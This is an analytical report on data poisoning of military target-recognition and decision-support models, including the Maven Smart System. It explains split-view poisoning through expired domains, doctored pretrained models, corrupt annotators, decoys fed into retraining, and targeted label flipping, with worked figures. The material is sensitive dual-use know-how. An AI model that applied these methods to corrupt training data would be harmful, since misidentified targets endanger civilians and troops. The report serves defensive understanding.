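# Data poisoning of military target-recognition models and the misidentification it can cause

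## How a targeting model learns what a target looks like

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. It matters to armed forces because they now use such models to search drone video, satellite pictures, radar returns and written reports for things to attack. A *targeting model* is a trained model that detects, classifies or ranks possible military targets, or informs the people who do. Someone who plants false examples in its training data may be able to make it mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one or friendly troops for the enemy, or overlook a real threat.

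Data poisoning is possible because a target-recognition model learns what a tank looks like from examples, not from a definition written by an engineer. A training program works through a large number of these examples and adjusts the model until its answers match the labels people have supplied.

### The path of one picture

A drone's camera records a frame of video showing a flatbed truck on a country road, and the system stores it with the time, place and sensor type. Someone then chooses which of many thousands of frames go into the training set. This choice affects how well the model works, since a model trained only on images of trucks in summer desert may do badly in snow.

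Next, an annotator draws a rectangle round the truck and picks a name from a list, perhaps "military truck" or "civilian truck". That name is the *label*, the answer attached to the training example. From several kilometres up, the vehicle may be a few dozen pixels long, and armies and building firms buy the same chassis. The label is therefore a judgement, and sometimes a guess, but the training program has no other source for the correct answer.

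Training itself is an exercise in minimising error. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the model at this stage as optimised to minimise a "loss function", a number that measures how far the model's answer lies from the label. Write x₁ for the first picture and y₁ for its label, and so on up to the last of n examples. Write f for the model and θ for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be many millions. The quantity to minimise is the average loss:

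L(θ) = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + loss(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

The program takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this until the average loss stops falling.

A common loss for classification tasks is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer. If the label is "military truck" and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, more than twenty times as much. If the truck actually belongs to a grain merchant, the label is false, but a model that rightly gives "military truck" a probability of only 0.1 still incurs the large loss. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which raises the probability the model gives to the false label.

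The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, who supplied it or why. Suppose a training set holds a hundred practically identical pictures of one type of truck, eighty labelled "civilian" and twenty "military". The probability of "military" that minimises the average loss is exactly 0.2, whatever the trucks really were. An accidental error and a deliberate one both have weight 1/n. One false label among a million examples therefore has very little influence, and models often cope well with careless labelling. But careless errors tend to be scattered, whereas an attacker can choose false examples that all push the model towards the same mistake.

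Before fielding the model, developers test it on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training set. The test measures how often the model's answers match those labels. If the test and training pictures come from the same tainted source, the model can get an excellent score and still misidentify real objects.

A deployed model classifies new, unlabelled pictures, usually with its parameters fixed. Developers later collect fresh data and retrain it, because opponents bring in new vehicles and camouflage and the seasons change. Detections that analysts have confirmed are a natural source of training data because they are recent, relevant and already labelled. If a hurried analyst confirms a mistaken detection, that error can end up in the training data.

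### Classifiers, detectors, radar and fused systems

The simplest kind of targeting model is a classifier. It takes a whole picture, or a cropped part of one, and returns one name from a fixed list. If "nothing" is not on the list, the classifier must still give a picture of an empty field one of the listed names.

An object detector finds objects in a large scene and names them, returning a set of boxes, each with a name and a confidence score. Its training loss covers both the position of the box and the name. Testers usually count a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the annotator's box by a set fraction, often half. Missing labels are a weakness for detectors in a way they are not for plain classifiers, because most detectors treat everything outside the boxes in a training picture as background. A vehicle that the annotator left unboxed therefore trains the model to ignore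 vehicles like it.

Radar target recognition applies the same methods to radar returns. Aircraft and satellites carry synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes of many pulses along the flight path into a picture and works at night and through cloud. The picture shows how strongly each surface reflects radio waves back to the antenna. A truck appears as a cluster of bright points that changes when the truck turns. People need special training to read such pictures, so a false label is probably harder to notice on one than on a photograph.

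A decision-support system combines the output of several such models with human reports, maps and records of friendly forces, and presents the result to the people who decide.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example in service is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests by its staff. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the Maven programme, which includes models for automatic target recognition, from the Maven Smart System, the platform that draws on those models and many other feeds and shows the result on a single map.

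The Maven installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose figure CSIS repeats, and the number has grown since. Feeds into such a platform include drone video, synthetic aperture radar, signals intelligence and documents; Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, adds troop records and the state of supplies. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user can select a detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that large language models in the system can also search thousands of detections for patterns over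 time. A false detection in one video may therefore end up in a count or pattern produced by another program.

Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's statement that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The official linked this growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. At the same event, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures come from officials who were promoting the system, and they don't show how many of the targets the system or its users had identified correctly.

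According to Vincent, Marine Corps commands at every level have been able to obtain accounts for their authorised personnel since 1 October 2026. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. This is a relief for analysts, but it has mixed effects on the risk from poisoned data. A single platform makes it easier to compare sources with one another. However, an error in a shared model reaches every user, and there are fewer separate systems to check it against.

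NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System. According to NATO (2026), it reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's accreditation board has cleared it for the classified network. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from late November, still describes an initial capability, but NATO's own account is the better authority. Forces News also reports that all 32 member nations have access. The system had more than 10,000 users by mid-2026, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Individual members are buying the software too. Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026). NATO keeps its data on its own servers, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating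 capability with NATO* (Rozouvan). Its adoption of the platform does not by itself show that it uses the same recognition models as the Americans.

In NATO's version, an officer told SIGNAL Media, if a nation supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the image's metadata keeps it out of the targeting workflow. This is a use of *provenance*, the documented origin and handling of data or of a model. The tag controls what users may do with the image, but it can't establish whether the image shows what its supplier believes it shows.

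### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

A *false positive* is a civilian or friendly object, such as a vehicle, that the model classifies as an enemy target. If nobody catches the error before a strike, the strike can kill or injure the people in and around the object, whether they are civilians or the attacking army's own soldiers. A *false negative* is a real enemy target that the model misses, such as a launcher that later fires on troops and endangers any civilians within its range.

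Developers trade missed targets against false alarms when they set the threshold, the confidence score above which the system displays a box. A lower threshold misses fewer launchers but flags more farm trucks. Because real targets are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most boxes wrong. For example, a district might have 10,000 civilian vehicles and 50 enemy ones. A model that wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles and finds 90% of the enemy ones would produce 100 false positives and 45 true detections. About seven boxes in ten would be wrong, although the model would have classified almost 99% of all vehicles correctly. Errors on this scale can occur without any poisoning, so a few more wrong boxes caused by poisoning will not stand out.

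### What an attacker may know and control

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The two aims that matter most for targeting are availability breakdown, which means making the model too unreliable to use, and integrity violation, which means making it give the particular wrong answers the attacker wants. Integrity violations are more dangerous in a targeting model, because a model that fails everywhere will probably fail its tests, and its owners will switch it off.

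NIST lists six capabilities an attacker may have. Data poisoning requires control over part of the training data, so that the attacker can insert examples or alter existing ones. The share of training examples the attacker controls is the *poisoning rate*. Often the attacker can influence the pictures but not the labels, and has to use examples whose labels look correct. This restricted form is called *clean-label poisoning*. The attacker might instead gain control of the model's parameters directly, which NIST treats separately as model poisoning, or of the source code, for instance through a third-party library. The remaining two capabilities, which apply to a finished model, are control over its inputs and query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the model's answers.

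Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, in which he sees at most its answers. Many laboratory experiments assume the attacker knows a good deal. A foreign intelligence service facing a model on a classified network would usually know less and could not simply send it test pictures, although it might practise on a similar public model. But an army's opponent has an advantage over the usual hacker, because he owns many of the vehicles that the sensors photograph. By deciding how to paint them and where to park them, he can influence the pictures to some extent without breaking into any computer.

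### Poisoning, evasion, input deception and stale data

A wrong box round the flatbed truck can have four quite different causes, which public discussion often mixes up.

With poisoning, the fault lies in the model. False examples went into the training set, and every copy of the trained model carries the error wherever it runs. *Evasion* leaves the training alone. The attacker crafts an input, say by painting a pattern on the truck, that a soundly trained model happens to misclassify, and the error disappears with the paint. (A backdoor combines the two, with a rule planted in training and a pattern in the field that sets it off.)

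*Input deception* means feeding false signals or records to a working system. Examples include an inflatable launcher in a field, a ship broadcasting a false position, and an invented report from an informant. The model may process this material correctly and still give a wrong answer because the material is false. A human analyst might well be misled by it too. Input deception becomes poisoning if the system later trains on the false material.

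The most familiar case of evasion being mistaken for data poisoning involves a toy turtle. Researchers 3D-printed it with a surface texture designed to make a Google image classifier mistake it for a rifle from almost any angle. This was evasion because they manipulated what a finished model saw and never touched its training data. NIST also classes manipulated inputs that make cars swerve into the opposite lane as evasion. A 2022 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, nevertheless cites the turtle as a real-world example of data poisoning, along with a Tesla that a Chinese firm steered into oncoming traffic. The article's broader warning about training data may still be right, but these two cases don't support it. They also call for a different remedy, because a developer who inspected every picture in the training set would find nothing wrong.

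*Stale data* is data that has become outdated without any attacker's involvement. A database may still list a building as a barracks after it has become a clinic, or the training pictures may be five years old and show vehicles that the enemy no longer drives. Official guidance separates this problem from sabotage. CISA's *AI Data Security* announces guidance that American agencies and foreign partners published in May 2025. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* summarises the three main risks in that guidance as tampering in the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data, and "data drift", the gradual change of data over time. An outdated record can be as deadly as a forged one, a possibility this report returns to when it discusses the 2026 strike at Minab in Iran.

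The four look alike on the analyst's screen. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the training data, the exact version of the model, and the inputs and records it used that day. Armed forces seldom make these public.

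## Where false data can enter

The drone that filmed the flatbed truck belonged to the army that would later use the model, but much of a targeting model's other training data has a longer and less certain history. Developers may start with a model that a company or university trained on pictures from the internet, train it further on pictures of military vehicles that contractors have labelled, and later update it with recordings from the front. Different people can tamper with the data at each stage, and the model's owner can see some stages much better than others.

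### Public datasets

The largest public collections of pictures are too big for anyone to check by hand. LAION-400M, released in 2021, covers about 408 million pictures. Like many such datasets, it is a list of web addresses and captions, without the pictures themselves, because storing them is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download each picture from the site that hosts it.

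*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can replace a picture after it is listed in a dataset but before it is downloaded. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Someone who later downloads the dataset gets the new picture under the old caption. The paper calls this "split-view" poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who train on it see different content.

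In 2022 researchers checked which of the domains hosting the pictures in ten datasets had expired, and what they would cost to buy. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, the share ranged from roughly 0.01% to 0.8%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M, a Korean dataset, was vulnerable on the day it was released. It had taken nearly a year to collect, and by then a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of its pictures.

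To find out whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. They left the captions alone because an attacker who bought domains could not have changed them. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong name they wanted in 60% of cases, but they had picked the exact picture in advance. A truck in wartime turns up at an unknown angle and in unknown light, and the experiment did not test whether the error would carry over to those conditions.

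The researchers bought some expired domains, but they harmed no one else's model because their server returned an error message for every picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, and the worst they found was a domain speculator serving advertisements in place of the pictures.

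Text data has a similar weakness. Many developers train language models on complete copies of Wikipedia, which its operator releases on a regular schedule. A false edit made shortly before an article is copied can survive in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have got false edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves and expected blocks on abusive accounts to keep the real figure lower.

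Dataset maintainers have since fixed part of the problem. The main remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. By the 2024 version of the study, six datasets, including LAION-400M, came with hashes of their images, and the researchers had added an option to check hashes to the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

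Checking each picture's hash also loses a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who enforced the check would throw away the other 1.8 million, although many site owners had probably just resized or compressed their pictures. The check also detects only changes made after the maintainer computed the hash, so a picture that was false from the start will pass.

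A military developer might avoid these giant collections and gather their own pictures from the open web. Strom (2021), a US Marine Corps major, considers this case in the thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID*. Its threat model draws on a French proposal to train a recognition model on open-source pictures of military vehicles. An opponent could post subtly altered, correctly labeled pictures online and wait for the developers to collect them. The opponent would not need access to the developers' computers, but would have to guess where they look for pictures.

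### Pretrained models

Developers seldom train an image model from scratch. They take a *pretrained model*, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. A model that has already learned to pick out edges, wheels and roads needs far fewer pictures of tanks. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that developing military recognition models without pretrained models or open datasets is very slow and sometimes impossible. If a pretrained model learned from poisoned data, an army that fine-tunes it can inherit the effects without ever having downloaded that data.

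An attacker who can't poison the original dataset can try to supply the developer with a doctored model. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) lists several routes. An untrustworthy company may do the training, an intruder may replace the model file on its host server, or someone may upload a tampered copy under a name almost identical to the real one. A demonstration called PoisonGPT used the last method with a language model.

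The new owner of a trained model receives a file of parameters, perhaps hundreds of millions of numbers, with no list of the examples used to train it. Testing the model reveals errors only on the inputs the owner tries. A hash or digital signature can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but not what data the publisher used to train the model.

### Commercial foundation models in military use

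The problem is largest for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers adapt to many tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that these models carry the weaknesses of web data into military systems. They point out that commercial foundation models lack traceability, a documented record of everything that went into a product, which is a standard requirement for military and safety-critical equipment. The training data comes from unknown sources across the web, and the large workforce that selects data and scores the models' answers is also hard to trace. An army that fine-tunes such a model for surveillance or targeting therefore cannot rule out that someone compromised it earlier. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models, and should find out whether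 they can build their own without commercial sources.

Some of their evidence concerns "jailbreaks", inputs that make a finished model ignore its restrictions. This is evasion, which doesn't involve the model's training data. The point about traceability is stronger and doesn't depend on the jailbreak evidence. But a missing record shows only that poisoning is possible, not that anyone has poisoned a model or that poisoned web pages would change which targets it picks.

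In 2024 much of the paper's evidence on military use came from proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that pictures from OpenAI's image generator could help train Pentagon systems to see the battlefield. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command has since used Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Where a commercial model's training data comes from now matters in practice to the people under those strikes. It is still unclear how much false text it would take to change a language model's ranking of targets, and experiments with captioned pictures can't settle the question.

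### Contracted labelling

Armed forces can hire companies to label training images, for example by drawing boxes around trucks. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes exponential growth in Pentagon contracts for companies that build and support AI systems. To plant false labels, an attacker must be on the labelling team or have leverage over someone who is, but doesn't need to alter the images. Hershkovitz describes workers who choose carefully which items to mislabel and hide the false answers among many correct ones. An annotator who mislabelled only one type of truck would still have an excellent overall score.

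The memorandum cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. It concludes from this that 3% to 5% of annotators, acting together, could significantly alter a model. It is plausible that a small group could have a large effect, because coordinated errors do more harm than scattered ones. But the 3% to 5% figure is a guess, and careless survey answers are weak evidence about trained annotators drawing boxes on military imagery.

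The share of labels an attacker can falsify depends heavily on how many people label each picture. Suppose 5% of annotators work for an attacker and the company assigns pictures at random. With one annotator per picture, the attacker controls 5% of the labels. If three people label each picture independently and the majority decides, the attacker needs at least two of the three, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. This protection disappears if the malicious annotators can choose their own pictures, or if one corrupt supervisor settles disagreements.

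Labeling by outside annotators is probably the external entry point that the army can monitor best. The army has every label and can usually find out who supplied it. It can compare annotators with one another and include images whose correct labels it already knows. It will also require security clearances for work on classified images, which keeps the workforce small and identifiable. Deliberate mislabeling is harder to detect in ambiguous images, such as one of a blurred truck, because honest annotators also disagree about them.

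### Data gathered in the field

Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, calls it almost a cliché that the American military's AI platforms are "only as good as their inputs". In wartime, the enemy supplies many of those inputs. An enemy can stage a false example with plywood, paint or a transmitter, but the example must get past the analysts and into a training set to poison the model.

Suppose an adversary places an inflatable missile launcher at the edge of a wood. A drone films it, the model labels it "launcher", and an analyst confirms the label. This is input deception. It becomes poisoning months later, when developers retrain the model on stored detections that include the decoy as a genuine launcher. The retrained model will probably be more likely to mistake similar decoys for launchers, and it may also become more confident in misidentifying harmless objects that resemble them,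 such as a farm trailer under a tarpaulin.

Disguise can produce the opposite error, causing the detector to miss real targets. If the enemy hides a real launcher under the cover of a civilian lorry and no analyst marks it as a target, retraining on that image teaches the detector to ignore similar vehicles.

The poisoning rate for the whole dataset can understate the effect on a rare class. Two hundred decoys among a million pictures make up only 0.02% of the total. But if the dataset contains just 1,000 examples of launchers, the decoys are a fifth of them. The rarest objects in a military dataset are often the most dangerous, so a modest number of decoys could matter a good deal.

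Spoofed signals can put false labels into training data, sometimes without any human mistake. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and developers can label radar images automatically by matching each bright shape on the sea with the broadcast from the same spot. If a warship broadcasts the identity of a fishing boat, the matching program labels the warship's radar image "fishing boat".

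The enemy may have put up the decoy only to waste an expensive missile, without considering training data, and nobody could tell why from the dataset.

The owner has the recording, with its time, place and sensor, but usually can't send someone to look at the object. The owner might learn after a strike that it was a decoy, if the wreckage turns out to be rubber and plywood. If somebody then changes the stored label to "decoy", the recording becomes useful training data. A second kind of sensor can also help, because a decoy that looks right in a photograph may look wrong on radar. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND report for the Pentagon, recommends combining data sources to make attacks harder.

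### Intelligence databases

Decision-support systems also process documents, including informants' reports, intercepted messages, news articles and lists of buildings. To corrupt these inputs, an attacker must get a person or program to accept a false record. The attacker might use a double agent or a forged document, or publish false articles for a collection program to pick up. OODA Loop's *information integrity is a national security must* warns that a state could generate thousands of fake articles, studies and reports, which a careful reader might dismiss but an AI system might not. Khlaaf and colleagues note that one contractor, Primer Technologies, advertised a platform for automatically generating targeting reports from public sources.

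Many language-model systems look up relevant documents in a store each time they answer a question. A false document in the store can mislead such a system without changing the model, and deleting the document removes the error. This is input deception rather than data poisoning, but Hershkovitz points out that the distinction disappears once an organisation uses the same store for further training. Deleting the document does not correct a model that has already learned from it, and its developers may have to train it again.

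Intelligence services have long guarded against false reports by recording who supplied each one, grading the source's reliability separately from the report's credibility, and looking for independent confirmation. These practices should also protect a training set if the grades stay attached to the documents. If a developer exports only the text, the training program gives a rumour and a well-confirmed report the same weight.

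### Insiders

An engineer, contractor or spy with write access to the training data can add examples and change labels directly. They can also alter the program that crops and resizes the pictures before training, which leaves the originals looking correct to anyone who inspects them. Hershkovitz adds that an intelligence service could place an agent inside a foreign laboratory or contractor. The memorandum also treats AI agents with standing access to internal data as a new kind of insider, because an intruder who took one over could change what data it collects.

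*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) states that, for an attacker with access, cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers. Gaining access to a classified network is difficult, and it is the hardest part of an insider's task. An insider who has access does not need expired domains or plywood launchers to introduce false data.

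In principle the owner can watch this entry point closely. Logs can show who changed which file, and hashes can reveal any difference between two versions of a dataset. Security vetting and requiring a second person to approve changes make tampering harder. The NSA (2025) and its partner agencies recommend measures including encryption, digital signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). These measures work better against outsiders than against an authorised employee, who can sign false data with a valid key.

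### How far secrecy protects a model

Military data are harder for an attacker to reach than captioned pictures on abandoned websites. Liezenga and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker could add invisible changes to military pictures, because strict security protects the data and the cameras. In their test on a detector of military and civilian vehicles, the attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial share of the training data, and they questioned whether such an attack would be practical.

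Strom found other obstacles, though in a much simpler setting of simulated points on a plane. An attacker who planted a single example had to make a change about 165 times as large, on average, as the one needed to deceive the finished classifier directly. An attacker who knew only the general pattern of the training data was also at "a considerable disadvantage" against one who had the data itself, and secrecy denies attackers that data. A real attacker could plant more than one example, so the figure of 165 is of little use for judging modern models.

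Hershkovitz replies that an adversary can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network, by corrupting a public dataset or model that its developers reuse. Both positions can be right. Classification protects the stages of development after the developers have brought in outside material, but it has no effect on the scenes an enemy arranges in front of a camera.

Curated datasets also tend to be small, so each example counts for more. In a set of 5,000 pictures, fifty false ones make up 1%, a hundred times the share of LAION-400M that an attacker could have controlled for $60. But getting those fifty past the guards and reviewers would be far more difficult, which for most attackers probably outweighs the advantage of a smaller dataset.

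### Warnings and confirmed cases

Several recent writers expect armed forces to try data poisoning. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis built on large amounts of data makes data corruption available as a military strategy, which could have serious consequences for civilians' use of data too. To show how many armed forces now depend on such analysis, they cite the American use of Maven, the decision-support systems that Russia, China and Israel are adopting, and Iran's reported use of commercial AI models to find and target American bases. This is good evidence of a motive, since the more an army relies on its data, the more an enemy gains by corrupting it.

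Data poisoning may also appeal to attackers because of its timing. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White describes it as mainly a pre-war activity, carried out long before the model goes into action. White also warns that the damage could spread to hospitals or aid agencies, because civilian and military systems share datasets. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, by another contributor to the same site, discusses poisoning opponents' models and cautions that American surveillance and targeting models are exposed to the same methods.

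As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that anyone has poisoned a targeting model in service. White expects data poisoning to "continue to occur" in peace and war, but names no case. Hershkovitz presents four prominent "real-world" cases, but none involves a weapon or targeting system, and two were research studies. In one, Carlini and colleagues changed nothing in LAION or Wikipedia. The other, from 2018, examined how false data could corrupt a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner.

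The other two cases involved real manipulation. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through their conversations with it. The Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites, has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it for training. It is harder to establish what any particular model has learned from that content.

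The lack of a confirmed military case is only weak evidence that none has happened. The attacker would want to keep a successful operation secret, and the victim might never notice it. An army that found poisoned data in its own model would also have a good reason not to announce it, since the attacker would then learn that his method had worked.

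## How false examples move the line between civilian and military

The simplest kind of poisoning works without a backdoor. False training examples change which features the model associates with military trucks, so it misclassifies ordinary civilian trucks as military.

### The attacker's problem contains the learner's

The attacker chooses only examples, and the training program then sets the model's parameters in its usual way. Researchers therefore describe poisoning as a two-level, or "bilevel", optimisation problem. Write D for the honest training data, P for the planted examples and θ*(P) for the parameters that come out of training on both:

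Learner: θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the average loss over D and P together

Attacker: choose P, within a fixed budget, to maximise the errors he wants from the model with parameters θ*(P)

The planted examples are included in the model's training loss, but the attacker's success is measured only on pictures that nobody has altered. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure that success. An indiscriminate attacker wants as much error as possible on typical data. A targeted attacker counts only errors on a chosen set, which in a military case might be pictures of farm trucks in one district.

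Finding the best P is hard because every change to a planted example changes the trained model, so in principle the attacker would have to retrain the model to see the effect of each change. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that approximate methods are attractive for this reason. Researchers are still working on exact solutions even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, as in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026). The formulation also tends to favour the attacker. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, for example, the developer trains on every example and discards none as suspicious. A real attacker would probably fall short of the optimum but may not need to reach it.

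### A threshold between two kinds of truck

Suppose a model classifies trucks by a single numerical feature. The feature's values follow a bell curve with variance 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 for civilian trucks and 4 for military trucks. The model averages the training examples under each label and sets its threshold midway between the two averages, at 2. It classifies any truck above the threshold as military, which misclassifies about 2.3% of the trucks in each group.

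Suppose 20% of the training examples labelled "military" are really typical civilian trucks. The average for that label falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, and the threshold moves to 1.6.

| | Honest data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of examples labelled "military" | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Civilian trucks classified as military | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Military trucks missed | 2.3% | 0.8% |
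| Average of the two error rates | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The poisoned model mistakes civilian trucks for military ones more than twice as often as before, which adds about 320 false positives per 10,000 civilian trucks. On an untampered test with equal numbers of both trucks, accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 96.9%, partly because the model also misses fewer military trucks. A developer who looked only at accuracy might put the change down to chance, and users might even welcome the drop in missed targets.

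The attacker could move the threshold just as far with fewer but more extreme examples. If 5% of the "military" examples had a value of −12, the average would again be 3.2. But no real truck has a value near −12, so anyone who plotted the data would notice the false examples. Typical civilian trucks labeled "military" have less effect per example, but the label is the only odd thing about them.

*Label flipping* means changing the labels on training pictures but not the pictures themselves. Flipping labels from "military" to "civilian" would raise the model's threshold for classifying an object as military, so it would miss more real targets.

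### Why random mistakes do less harm

Careless annotators can mislabel more trucks than the attacker without moving the threshold, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose there are equally many trucks of each kind, and the annotators mislabel 20% of each, producing twice as many false labels as the attacker did. The "civilian" average rises to 0.8 and the "military" average falls to 3.2, so the midpoint is still 2.

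The cancellation is exact here only because the example is symmetrical, but a more general result dates from 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof. Suppose chance flips each label with probability η, which is less than one half, and a model has a true error rate of R. The model disagrees with a label in two situations. Either the label is right and the model is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the model is right, which has probability η(1 − R). The total is

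disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)R

Because 1 − 2η is positive, a model with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement with the noisy labels, so training still favours it. With 20% of labels flipped, models with true error rates of 3% and 10% would disagree with 21.8% and 26% of the labels. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 4.2, so training needs more data to distinguish the two models. In the proof, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which means nearly three times as many at 20% noise as with no noise, and 25 times as many at 40%.

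Diochnos also covers an intermediate case, in which labels are selected at random and an adversary chooses whether to flip each selected label. The same number of examples is still enough, because leaving a label unflipped only helps the learner.

An attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel can cause an error rate higher than the share of labels he changes. Suppose that just over 10% of all the pictures show one model of flatbed, and an attacker flips slightly more than half of their labels. Most flatbeds now have the wrong label, though he has changed only a little over 5% of the dataset. A learner that gives every flatbed the most common label will misclassify all of them, so its total error will be more than 10%. Diochnos proves a version of this for a simple class of models, in which flipping slightly more than e/2 of the labels forces an error of at least e on a learner that minimises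 its training mistakes.

Real annotators also make some systematic errors. They may consistently label one civilian model as its military counterpart. If most labels for that model are wrong, these honest mistakes do the same damage as an attack.

### Flexible models and small groups

With enough data, a neural network comes closer to estimating what share of similar examples have each label than to placing its threshold midway between two averages. This makes it much harder to fool in the truck example. If the training set has equally many examples under each label, typical civilian trucks still have five correct labels for every false one. An ideal flexible learner would therefore give such a truck about a 17% probability of being military, up from almost zero, but the point at which the probability passes 50% would stay at exactly 2.

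The attack would fail if the system displayed only vehicles with a score above 50%. But an army worried about missing launchers might set the display threshold at 15%, and then the system would draw a box around every civilian truck.

Flexibility also makes a model easier to poison, because a flexible model can learn a separate rule for a small group of examples. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) introduced *subpopulation poisoning*, which exploits this. The attacker tries to lower accuracy on one group and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The attacker needs no trigger and doesn't have to know in advance which pictures the model will see.

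In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied this attack with flipped labels. They point out that if a model treats each group separately, flipping more than half of a group's labels is enough to change the model's answer for the whole group. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, they found that larger models were more vulnerable, probably because they have more capacity to memorise unusual groups. However, groups that a person would recognise, such as "grain trucks in this province", are harder to poison than groups the attacker picks by how the model represents the data.

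Experiments with flipped labels also show that the effect depends heavily on the attacker's aim. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports on indiscriminate flips of 5% to 20% of the labels in two standard sets of small images. On handwritten digits, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by about 7 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, by less than one point.

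*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a targeted attack on a model that classifies vehicles by sound. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", or 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the training examples, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by no more than about 3 points. According to the paper, a change of that size is within the normal variation between training runs. Missile launchers are likely to be at least as rare in a military dataset, so a model could stop recognising them with just as little effect on its overall accuracy.

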